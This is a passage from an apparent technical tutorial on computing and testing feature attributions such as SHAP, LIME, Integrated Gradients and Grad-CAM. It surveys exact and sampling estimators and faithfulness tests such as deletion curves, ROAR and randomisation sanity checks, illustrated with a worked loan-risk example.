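In the first tree, an applicant with a missed payment goes down a branch where 80% of the training records have high debt, which gives 54. If only the debt is known, the algorithm splits the applicant evenly between the two branches of the first question before using the debt, which gives 40. The two path-dependent rows match the causal attributions for "missed payments cause debt" and "debt causes missed payments", because both calculations use the dependence between the features in one direction only. However, the training algorithm chooses the order of the questions without using any information about causes. The shap library uses the path-dependent variant when the user supplies no background data, so a lender who wants marginal SHAP needs to supply some.

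Newer tree algorithms replace the sum over coalitions with an integral. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) explain in *ShapleyOG* that each leaf defines a game whose value is a product with one factor per feature, and that the Shapley values of such a game are integrals of polynomials in a single variable. Evaluating the polynomial at about half as many points as there are features gives the exact integral, and a graphics card can process the points in parallel. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tests a method of this kind on models too large for an independent reference by checking whether the attributions add up as efficiency requires. Any user can run the same check on TreeSHAP, but it cannot detect errors in estimators that force the total to be right.

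### Permutation sampling

For a model with no convenient structure, the simplest estimator averages each feature's credit over a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. Each order of $n$ features requires $n+1$ coalition values, but those of the empty and full coalitions are the same for every order.

With the all-zero baseline, the missed payment gets either 20 or 40 points in any one order of the loan features. The average over many random orders approaches 30, with a standard error of 10 points divided by the square root of the number of orders, so 100 orders leave an error of about 1 point. Also running each order in reverse removes the error here, because debt then joins before the missed payment in one order and after it in the other, and each feature gets the interaction in one of the two orders. This works for any game whose interactions involve at most two features.

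Permutation sampling works for any value function, and its estimates are correct on average. The attributions from each feature order add up to the right total, so a correct total doesn't show how accurate the individual attributions are.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's estimator for arbitrary models, KernelSHAP, replaces the averaging with a regression. It fits their additive function $g(z')$ to the coalition values and gives a coalition with $|z'|$ of the $M$ features the weight

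$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

With four features, coalitions of one, two and three features have weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. (Some papers leave out the factor $M-1$, which rescales all the weights and doesn't affect the fit.) The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so $\phi_0$ must equal $v(\varnothing)$ and the attributions must add up to the prediction minus $\phi_0$.

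In the loan model without the postcode, the missed payment alone raises the output by 20 and the debt alone raises it by 10, and both coalitions have the same weight. The regression therefore minimises $(\phi_m - 20)^2 + (\phi_h - 10)^2$ subject to $\phi_m + \phi_h = 50$. The two targets add up to 30, which leaves 20 of the 50 points. Least squares splits these equally, giving the Shapley values $\phi_m = 30$ and $\phi_h = 20$. In 1988, Charnes and co-authors proved that this regression gives the Shapley values for every game if it includes all coalitions.

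KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the possible feature coalitions. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the shap library chooses this sample. The library starts with the coalitions that have the largest weights, which are those with one feature present or one absent. The next layer contains those with two present or two absent. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, the library includes all 30 coalitions in the first layer and all 210 in the second. It then draws the other 960 at random from the rest, which is one reason rankings vary between runs. Kelodjou and colleagues propose including all 910 coalitions in the third layer and drawing only the last 50 at random. If the budget ends exactly at a complete layer, such as at 240, no coalitions are drawn at random.

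### Better choices of coalitions

Musco and Witter keep the regression but sample coalitions according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each row of data can influence a least-squares fit. The score for a coalition $S$ of $n$ features is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$, so every coalition size is equally likely. KernelSHAP's weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, they make a coalition of size 1 about five times as likely to be drawn as one of size 10.

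Their method, Leverage SHAP, provably brings the regression's error close to the minimum with high probability, using on the order of $n \log n$ coalition evaluations. The resulting error in the attributions also depends on how well an additive function can fit the game, so strong interactions require more evaluations. Because of this dependence, the guarantee does not contradict the hardness result.

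Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP computes the exact attributions, using ten coalition evaluations per feature. They measured the squared distance between the estimated and true attributions, divided by the squared length of the true ones. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the median corresponds to an error of about 30% for basic KernelSHAP, 13% for the version in the shap library and 10% for Leverage SHAP. On census data, the corresponding errors were 20%, 7% and 3%.

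Both of the better methods use paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement. Musco and Witter found that pairing alone cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). Any value function is the sum of an odd part, $\tfrac12[v(S) - v(\bar S)]$, and an even part, $\tfrac12[v(S) + v(\bar S)]$, where $\bar S$ is the complement of $S$. Only the odd part contributes to Shapley values, and pairing separates it from the even part.

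| Coalition | $v$ | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −25 | 35 |
| Missed payment | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Debt | 20 | −5 | 25 |
| Both | 60 | 25 | 35 |

In the odd column, the missed payment adds 30 points whether it joins first (from −25 to 5) or second (from −5 to 25). Debt adds 20 either way. In the even column, each feature subtracts 10 points if it joins first and adds 10 if it joins second, so its average contribution is zero.

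### Estimators that model interactions

An additive function can't represent the loan model's interaction, and the same limitation makes KernelSHAP inaccurate on small samples from more complicated games. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to the regression. In the loan model, it would fit the 20-point interaction as a separate term, then divide it equally between the interacting features. The number of products grows so quickly that Fumagalli and colleagues report no results for the third-order version on problems with 60 or more features.

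Another option is to fit a tree ensemble to the sampled coalition values and compute its exact SHAP values with TreeSHAP. The ensemble will not match the game perfectly, so the RegressionMSR estimator corrects the result. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), which uses RegressionMSR in causal inference, describes the correction as a second, sampling-based estimate applied to what the ensemble failed to fit. Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, uses the tree ensemble only to identify important interactions, then runs a regression on the most important ones that belong to the odd part.

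The table shows each estimator's mean squared error as a percentage of permutation sampling's, with about 100 coalition evaluations per feature.

| Model explained | Features | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, film reviews | 14 | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Trees, cancer diagnosis | 30 | 29% | 273% | 4% |
| Trees, US health survey | 79 | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| Trees, crime in communities | 101 | 28% | 21% | 5% |

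OddSHAP needs at least about ten evaluations per feature. With fewer, it has too little data for its regression and returns the SHAP values of the tree ensemble. Including too many interactions causes overfitting, so the number it includes depends on how many evaluations are available.

No estimator is best for every model. One alternative to OddSHAP assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the cancer trees, but 35 times OddSHAP's on the language model. Fumagalli and colleagues found that such interactions are mostly negligible in trees but not in deep networks.

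All of these methods fix their sampling scheme before evaluating any coalitions. Rundel and colleagues' ShapleyOG instead chooses each new pair of coalitions based on the values already observed. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the remaining coalition values and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It then evaluates the pair expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the SHAP values.

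In tests on 14 problems with 14 to 111 features, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, where each evaluation computes one coalition value. It reached OddSHAP's accuracy with up to half as many evaluations, although OddSHAP and other methods still beat it on some problems with 20 features or fewer. Choosing the pairs also takes time, from under a minute for 1,024 evaluations to about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger problems. OddSHAP is faster overall if one evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time if one takes 0.1 seconds or more. A model that takes a millisecond per run reaches 0.1 seconds per evaluation when it processes 100 background records one after another.

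### Fewer background records

The amount of computation also depends on the number of background records. Sampling them at random adds an error that no choice of coalitions can remove. In the loan model, the missed payment's marginal attribution of 16 is an average of values between 0 and 40, and an estimate from 100 random records has a standard error of 1.6 points. Ten records chosen in the right proportions (four with both problems, four with neither and one with each problem alone) would give exactly 16.

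*Compress then explain*, by Hubert Baniecki and co-authors, applies this idea to real data using kernel thinning, an algorithm that selects a small set of records whose distribution stays close to that of the full data. The method still estimates the marginal SHAP values for the full data, unlike the cluster averages discussed earlier, which define a different game. Hwang and colleagues confirm that compression can reduce how much the sizes of the attributions vary between runs, though the rankings varied about as much as with random records.

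### Neural networks

DeepSHAP uses the layers of a neural network to avoid sampling coalitions. It runs the network on the input and on a background record, computes the difference in each unit's activation, and passes the difference in output back through the layers, dividing it at each unit among the units that feed into it. Averaging the results over several background records approximates marginal SHAP. The result is exact for a linear network, but a nonlinear network can combine features in ways that the layer-by-layer division misses. FastSHAP trains a second network to return SHAP values directly. Each explanation then takes a single pass through that network, and its accuracy depends on how well the network learned the task.

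Neither method gives a limit on how far its answer is from the true value. VeriSHAP, by Boetius and colleagues, does, using techniques for proving safety properties of neural networks. It starts with all coalitions in one group and computes lower and upper limits on the network's output over that group, which give limits on every SHAP value. It then splits the group into coalitions with and without a certain feature, computes new limits for each half, and keeps splitting until the limits are tight enough or meet.

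VeriSHAP found the exact single-baseline values in 34 seconds for a network that recognises handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 squares. There are $2^{64}$ coalitions, but the algorithm could settle large groups of them in one step because the output was constant across many of them. With tabular data and 100 background records, it reached exact values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions. It found useful bounds on the values for one dataset with 60 features in 13 seconds, but failed on three datasets with fewer features. The networks were small, and these results give no evidence that the method would work on a large language model.

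### LIME and occlusion

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016, a year before SHAP. Like KernelSHAP, it removes random sets of features, runs the model and fits an additive function to the outputs. The regression that Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, uses for text is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{z} e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl[v(z) - \phi_0 - \phi^\top z\bigr]^2 + \alpha\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

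Here $D(z)$ is the distance between coalition $z$ and the complete input, $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood, and the last term keeps the coefficients small. The method differs from KernelSHAP only in that the user chooses the weights and nothing requires the coefficients to add up to the prediction.

The width of the neighbourhood affects LIME's coefficients even in the loan model. Suppose LIME uses all four combinations of missed payment and debt, the zero baseline and no penalty. With a very wide neighbourhood, the combinations have equal weights and the coefficients are 30 and 20, the same as the Shapley values. But the intercept is 5, so the fitted function predicts a risk of 55 for an applicant whose risk is 60. As the neighbourhood narrows, the coefficients rise towards 40 and 30.

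Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, removes one feature at a time and records the drop in output, $\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. It needs only $n+1$ evaluations, and its scores have a clear meaning. For images, the analyst covers one patch at a time; for text, the analyst deletes a word or replaces it with a placeholder. Because occlusion removes only one feature at a time, it counts interactions more than once and can miss features that can replace each other.

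### Gradient methods

The gradient of a model at an input shows how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Neural network software can compute it for all features in one backward pass, so the amount of computation hardly depends on whether the input has ten features or a million pixels.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope in that feature, $\phi_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. If we treat the loan formula as a smooth function, its slope is $20 + 20h$ in the missed payment and $10 + 20m$ in debt. The applicant has $m = h = 1$, so the attributions are 40 and 30. Their total of 70 again exceeds the 50 points to be shared, because both slopes include the full interaction.

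Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt$$

On the line from the all-zero record to the applicant, $m$ and $h$ both equal $t$. The slope in the missed payment is $20 + 20t$, which averages 30, and the slope in debt is $10 + 20t$, which averages 20. The two attributions add up to 50, which is the change in the model's output along the line. With this method, the total always matches that change if the integral is accurate. In practice, software computes the gradient at a few dozen or a few hundred points on the line, and it needs more points if the total is wrong.

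Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values here because the loan formula is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. If the last term were $20m^2h$, every applicant would have the same risk as before, since $m$ is always 0 or 1, and the single-baseline Shapley values would still be 30 and 20. Integrated Gradients would instead give 33.3 and 16.7, because it evaluates the model at intermediate values such as half a missed payment, where no record exists and the two formulas differ. For pixels, intermediate values are meaningful. Averaging Integrated Gradients over many background records instead of using one baseline gives expected gradients, which the shap library offers as a fast approximation to SHAP.

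Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which Selvaraju and co-authors published in 2017, applies to convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters over them. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse map $A^k$ that shows where in the image it responds. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to every cell of the map, averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells to get one weight per map, and adds up the weighted maps:

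$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Software then enlarges the map $L$ to the image's size and displays it as a heat map. Setting negative values to zero removes all evidence against the class, and the map's values don't add up to the class score. The method shows which region mattered but cannot divide a prediction among features, so it has no counterpart for the loan model.

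### Choosing a method

The estimators from permutation sampling to ShapleyOG work with any value function, including the conditional one, if the analyst can compute it for a given coalition. The shortcuts for linear models, trees and networks each work for a particular value function, so the analyst should choose the value function first.

| Model | Features and budget | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
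| Linear | Any | Coefficient times distance from the mean | Exact marginal SHAP |
| Tree ensemble | Any | Interventional TreeSHAP | Exact marginal SHAP for the background records used |
| Any fast model | Up to about 20 | Enumeration of all coalitions | Exact for the chosen value function |
| Any model | More than 20, under 10 evaluations per feature | Leverage SHAP or paired KernelSHAP | Estimate |
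| Any model | More than 20, up to about 100 evaluations per feature | OddSHAP, or ShapleyOG if each evaluation takes 0.1 s or longer | Estimate |
| Small neural network | Up to about 25, sometimes 60 | VeriSHAP | Exact values or proven limits |
| Large neural network | Thousands of pixels or tokens | Integrated Gradients | Not SHAP; adds up to the difference from a baseline |
| Convolutional network | Image regions only | Grad-CAM | Not SHAP; heat map |

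An analyst can often shrink a large problem by treating groups of pixels or whole words as single features. Delaunay evaluated 512 coalitions of words in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per input for language models that return a decision in one pass. Evaluating that many would take far too long for a model that must write a long answer for each coalition.

The lender needs none of the estimators for its own model. If it switched to a tree ensemble with 30 features, interventional TreeSHAP would still give exact marginal values. Any remaining sampling error would come from the choice of background records, and the lender could remove it by using all of them.

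## Testing faithfulness by removing features

An exact calculation gives the correct SHAP values for the chosen value function, but it doesn't show how well those values match what the model does when its inputs change. Researchers most often test this by removing features and recording how the output changes. They use many versions of this test and haven't agreed on a standard. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on automatic metrics for explanations of all kinds and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

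In the basic procedure, the tester removes features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the model's output after each removal. The tester then repeats this with the features in random order. If the attributions are faithful, the output should fall faster in the first run than in the second.

### Scores for a ranking

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest attributions and $v$ the value function that the test uses to fill in removed features. Four scores are common:

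| Score | Formula | Sign of a faithful ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | $D(k) = v(N \setminus T_k)$ for $k = 0, \dots, n$ | Falls early, so the area under it is small |
| Insertion curve | $I(k) = v(T_k)$ for $k = 0, \dots, n$ | Rises early, so the area under it is large |
| Comprehensiveness | $v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k)$ | Large |
| Sufficiency | $v(N) - v(T_k)$ | Small |

For images, the deletion test is called pixel-flipping, the name that *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses. The area under the deletion curve is its average height:

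$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{D(k-1)+D(k)}{2}$$

In the loan model with marginal filling, the SHAP ranking gives the smallest deletion area of all six orders:

| Removal order | Predicted risk | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, debt, postcode (SHAP ranking) | 60 → 40 → 33 → 33 | 39.8 |
| Debt, missed payment, postcode | 60 → 45 → 33 → 33 | 41.5 |
| Average of all six orders | 60 → 48.3 → 39.3 → 33 | 44.7 |
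| Postcode, debt, missed payment | 60 → 60 → 45 → 33 | 50.5 |

For the top feature alone, comprehensiveness is 60 − 40 = 20 and sufficiency is 60 − 45 = 15. For the top two, they are 27 and 0. Testers usually average each score over several values of $k$.

All four scores depend only on the order of the features. Attributions of 16, 11 and 0 get the same scores as attributions of 26, 1 and 0, so a good score is not evidence that the sizes of the attributions are right.

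### An attribution is not the effect of removal

It is tempting to check the sizes by comparing each SHAP value with the drop in output when that feature is removed. In the loan model they don't match, even though the SHAP values are exact and the test uses the same marginal filling:

| Removed | Risk falls to | Drop | Sum of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Debt | 45 | 15 | 11 |
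| Both | 33 | 27 | 27 |

The drops differ from the SHAP values because the two features interact. Starting from the mean risk of 33, knowing only the missed payment adds 12 points and knowing only the debt adds 7. Knowing both adds another 8, which SHAP splits equally, giving 12 + 4 = 16 for the missed payment and 7 + 4 = 11 for the debt. Removing either feature loses all 8 of those points, so the drops are 12 + 8 = 20 and 7 + 8 = 15. Removing both loses the 8 points only once, so the drop in the last row is 12 + 7 + 8 = 27, which equals the sum of the SHAP values.

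This holds for every game. If $\Delta_T$ is the Harsanyi dividend of a set of features $T$, then

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{T \ni i} \Delta_T, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta_T}{|T|}$$

Removing a feature lowers the model's output by the sum of all the dividends that involve it. A dividend is the part of the output due to a set of features together and not to any smaller set within it. The feature's Shapley value includes only its share of each dividend, which is split equally among the features in the set. The drop in output equals the Shapley value for every feature if the features don't interact.

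Changing the applicant's record to show no missed payment lowers the risk by 40 points, not 16 or 20. Marginal filling lowers it by only 20 points on average because half of the background records also have a missed payment.

The drop can also be smaller than the attribution. Suppose a different model predicts a risk of 60 for anyone with a missed payment or high debt, and 10 for everyone else. The mean risk in the lender's records is then 40, and SHAP gives the applicant's missed payment and debt 10 points each. As in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction. Comprehensiveness for the top feature is therefore 0, the same as for a ranking that puts the postcode first. Sufficiency distinguishes the two rankings, because keeping only the missed payment leaves the risk at 60, while keeping only the postcode lowers it to 40.

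Delaunay observed the same problem in language models instructed to treat a patient's note as urgent if it contained either of two code words. When a note contained both, deleting one left the probability of "urgent" at 0.97 or higher. Occlusion's rankings had an average comprehensiveness of 0.46 in these cases, compared with 0.72 for KernelSHAP's.

### Tests that share the method's assumptions

The test needs a value function too, and it tends to favour an attribution that uses the same one. Marginal SHAP ranks the applicant's missed payment first and debt second. Conditional SHAP ranks debt first, with the missed payment and the postcode tied. Each ranking has the smaller deletion area when the test fills in features its own way:

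| Filling used by the test | Area for the marginal ranking | Area for the conditional ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 39.8 | 41.5 or 45.5, depending on how the tie is broken |
| Conditional | 53.5 | 51.5 |

With conditional filling, removing the missed payment first has no effect, because the postcode still reveals it. Removing the debt first lowers the risk to 54. The test therefore can't show which value function is right, because the tester already chose one when deciding how to fill in the removed features.

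Infidelity, a score that does use the sizes of the attributions, has the same difficulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $\phi^\top I$ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets hold the actual drop. Lower is better. When the test resets some of the applicant's features from 1 to 0, the predicted drop is the sum of their attributions:

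| Reset to 0 | Actual drop | SHAP (30, 20) predicts | Occlusion (40, 30) predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Debt | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 70 |

If the test resets one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 100. If it always resets both, SHAP has 0 and occlusion has 400. If it is equally likely to reset the first feature, the second, or both, SHAP has the lower infidelity, at 67 compared with 133 for occlusion. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced the measure, shows that many existing attribution methods minimise infidelity for some particular choice of $I$.

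This affects published comparisons. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, a form of occlusion that replaces each removed feature with its mean. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted tree ensemble on each of 32 datasets. From each dataset they chose, where possible, five records per class that all three models classified correctly and five per class that all three misclassified. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 200 samples per explanation.

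One of Pereira and colleagues' scores, the faithfulness estimate, measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely the attributions agree with the changes in prediction when features are perturbed. Another, selectivity, is a version of the deletion test. They grouped the models into ten bands by classification performance. The table shows the range of the band averages for correctly classified records.

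| Score | Feature ablation | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.57 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature ablation scores clearly better than the other two methods on the faithfulness estimate, but Pereira and colleagues suggest this is because the method and the score perturb features in a similar way. On selectivity, the three methods never differ by more than about 0.04 within a band. The benchmark compared them only with one another, not with a random ranking, so it's hard to say whether any of them did well.

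KernelSHAP's low scores may also be partly due to sampling error. Apart from one dataset with 1,776 features, the datasets averaged fewer than 40, so 200 samples is roughly five per feature, and fewer once one-hot encoding adds columns. Musco and Witter found noticeable errors even with ten samples per feature.

Some removal scores barely vary with the number of features removed or the attribution method used. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a fidelity score of about 0.62 for a boosted tree ensemble whether the test removed the top 3 features or the top 82, and almost identical scores for SHAP and LIME.

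### Measuring probability or log-odds

The scale of the output can also change which method wins. Delaunay tested word attributions for a language model with 0.8 billion parameters that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The 100 test inputs were pairs of sentences, where the model judged whether one follows from the other, and invented notes about emergency patients. The test removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and averaged the results. These are the scores for the patient notes when the model chose among three levels of urgency:

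| Method | Comprehensiveness, probability | Comprehensiveness, log-odds | Sufficiency | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.433 | 2.557 | 0.059 | 0.197 |
| LIME | 0.464 | 2.811 | −0.022 | 0.152 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 2.868 | −0.065 | 0.122 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.446 | 2.811 | −0.053 | 0.130 |
| Random ranking | 0.056 | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.561 |

All four methods do far better than random, and the differences between them are small. LIME has the highest comprehensiveness when measured in probability, and KernelSHAP has the highest when measured in log-odds. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident when given only the top-ranked words than when given the whole note, which also contained neutral sentences.

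The log-odds and probability scales differ most when the model is nearly certain. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two warning signs from a note lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.70 to 0.30. Scores measured in probability therefore give more weight to inputs on which the model is unsure.

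In Delaunay's pooled results from four models, KernelSHAP computed on log-odds also did better on a test that shared its scale. It beat ordinary KernelSHAP when the test measured comprehensiveness in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but there was no significant difference when the test used probability (adjusted p = 0.61).

### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests, which critics also raise against marginal SHAP, is that the altered inputs are unlike the training data. The output may drop because the removed feature mattered, or only because the model is unreliable on such inputs.

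Delaunay's results show a sign of this on the three-way question about sentence pairs, where the test either deleted words or replaced them with a placeholder. Switching from deletion to the placeholder raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowered KernelSHAP's from 0.66 to 0.58, shrinking KernelSHAP's lead over chance from 0.46 to 0.29. The placeholder seems to have disturbed the model even when it replaced unimportant words.

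The effect can be much larger with images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

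### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed attributions for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the attribution method is good, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. They trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets.

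An initial check of retraining after feature removal used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with all 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

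In ROAR tests on photographs, three gradient methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking. The only methods that did clearly better combined many noisy gradient maps, either by squaring and averaging them or by taking their variance.

However, the retrained model is a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lender blanks out the missed payment in every record and retrains. The new model can use the postcode instead, since the two are always equal, and its predictions will be just as accurate. Under ROAR, the missed payment would then appear unimportant, although the original model relied on it most. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy should drop once every copy of the information is gone, so testers should remove features in stages. This shows that the missed payment and the postcode matter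 as a group, but not which of them the original model used.

ROAR can also give a high score to an attribution that doesn't depend on the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) construct an example with two independent coin flips, where the label is the result of the first. If a badly trained model uses the second flip, a faithful attribution will rank that flip highest. But a model retrained without the second flip still has perfect accuracy, so ROAR counts the attribution as a failure. An attribution that always ranks the first flip highest gets the best possible score, whichever flip the model uses.

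Song and colleagues found a related bias in images. A network retrained on bird photographs had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when half of the picture was removed as one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing scattered pixels destroys little of it. Song and colleagues then blurred the heat maps of several attribution methods. Although blurring can't add any information about the model, a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently, in 78 of 81.

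### Keeping features instead of removing them

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of ROAR's surprising result to negative attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so strongly negative ones stay in the image. Suppose wheels count more towards "truck" than towards "car". ROAR then removes wheels from photographs of trucks, where their attribution is high and positive, but leaves them in photographs of cars, where their attribution for "car" is negative. Only cars now have wheels, so a retrained network can recognise cars by them. Cai and colleagues prove that this removal makes such shared features more informative about the class than before.

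One remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their attribution. In an example with Integrated Gradients, removing 90% of the features in this order left accuracy 6% lower than random removal did. Redundant features remain a problem, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain. A good attribution should then preserve accuracy.

They also propose a version that fine-tunes only the last layer of the original network. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the model being explained. Full retraining can teach the network to use the postcode in place of the missed payment, so it would perform equally well with either one removed. Fine-tuning only the last layer prevents this substitution if the frozen earlier layers ignore the postcode.

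Cai and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets. All three did worse than random under ROAR. When the test instead kept the top-ranked features, Integrated Gradients consistently came first, as Cai and colleagues had predicted from theory. They use this agreement partly to justify the new test, so the result is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is more faithful. The test also replaced removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. They defend this choice by arguing that an attribution has meaning only relative to its baseline, but the choice still gives Integrated Gradients an advantage.

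In the new tests, Integrated Gradients unexpectedly performed almost the same as a random ranking on ImageNet for SwinT, a transformer-based image model. The paper suggests that gradients may be close to zero along most of the line from the baseline to the image, or that interactions between features may cancel out. It illustrates cancellation with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, explained at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The two inputs are equal at every point on the line, so the gradients are zero and both features get zero attribution. Their Shapley values are also zero, because each feature adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second. Yet resetting either feature alone to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

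## Testing faithfulness where the right answer is known

Nobody knows in advance which features a trained network uses, so a removal test can only compare attributions with the network's behaviour on altered inputs. Testers can instead build the data or the model so that they know which features matter, then check whether the attribution identifies them.

The loan formula is one such model. It contains no postcode term, so marginal SHAP must give the postcode zero, and any other result would be a software fault. The correct size of an attribution is harder to determine because it depends on the value function. Most tests therefore check only whether the attribution picks out the features that the model must use and leaves out the ones it can't use.

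Human judgment can't supply the right answer because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network may use different features from the ones people use. If a heat map highlights the bird in a photograph but the network relies on the sky, a viewer will wrongly accept the map as faithful.

### Randomising the model

The least demanding test checks whether an attribution depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time with the others left intact, and recomputed the attributions. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its attributions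 can't reflect a real relationship between images and labels.

They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and of smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The label test used only the smaller networks. The results for randomised weights were:

| Method | Change in the heat map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Large | Pass |
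| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the outline of the object remains | Depends on whether the comparison includes signs |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its map by Grad-CAM's. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from both look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. The outline in the third row appears because both methods in that row multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, so a black background gets zero whatever the weights are, and the digit stands out.

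SHAP was not among the methods tested. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) later ran a shorter version of the check, randomising only the last layer. The rank correlation between attributions before and after randomisation was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for both gradients and Integrated Gradients, and 0.49 for occlusion. SHAP had the lowest correlation of the seven methods compared, which is the best result on this test.

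A low correlation can also come from noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for the structural similarity index, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two heat maps, the index multiplies a term that compares their average values by a term that compares their patterns. Apart from a small constant added to the top and bottom of the fraction, the second term is

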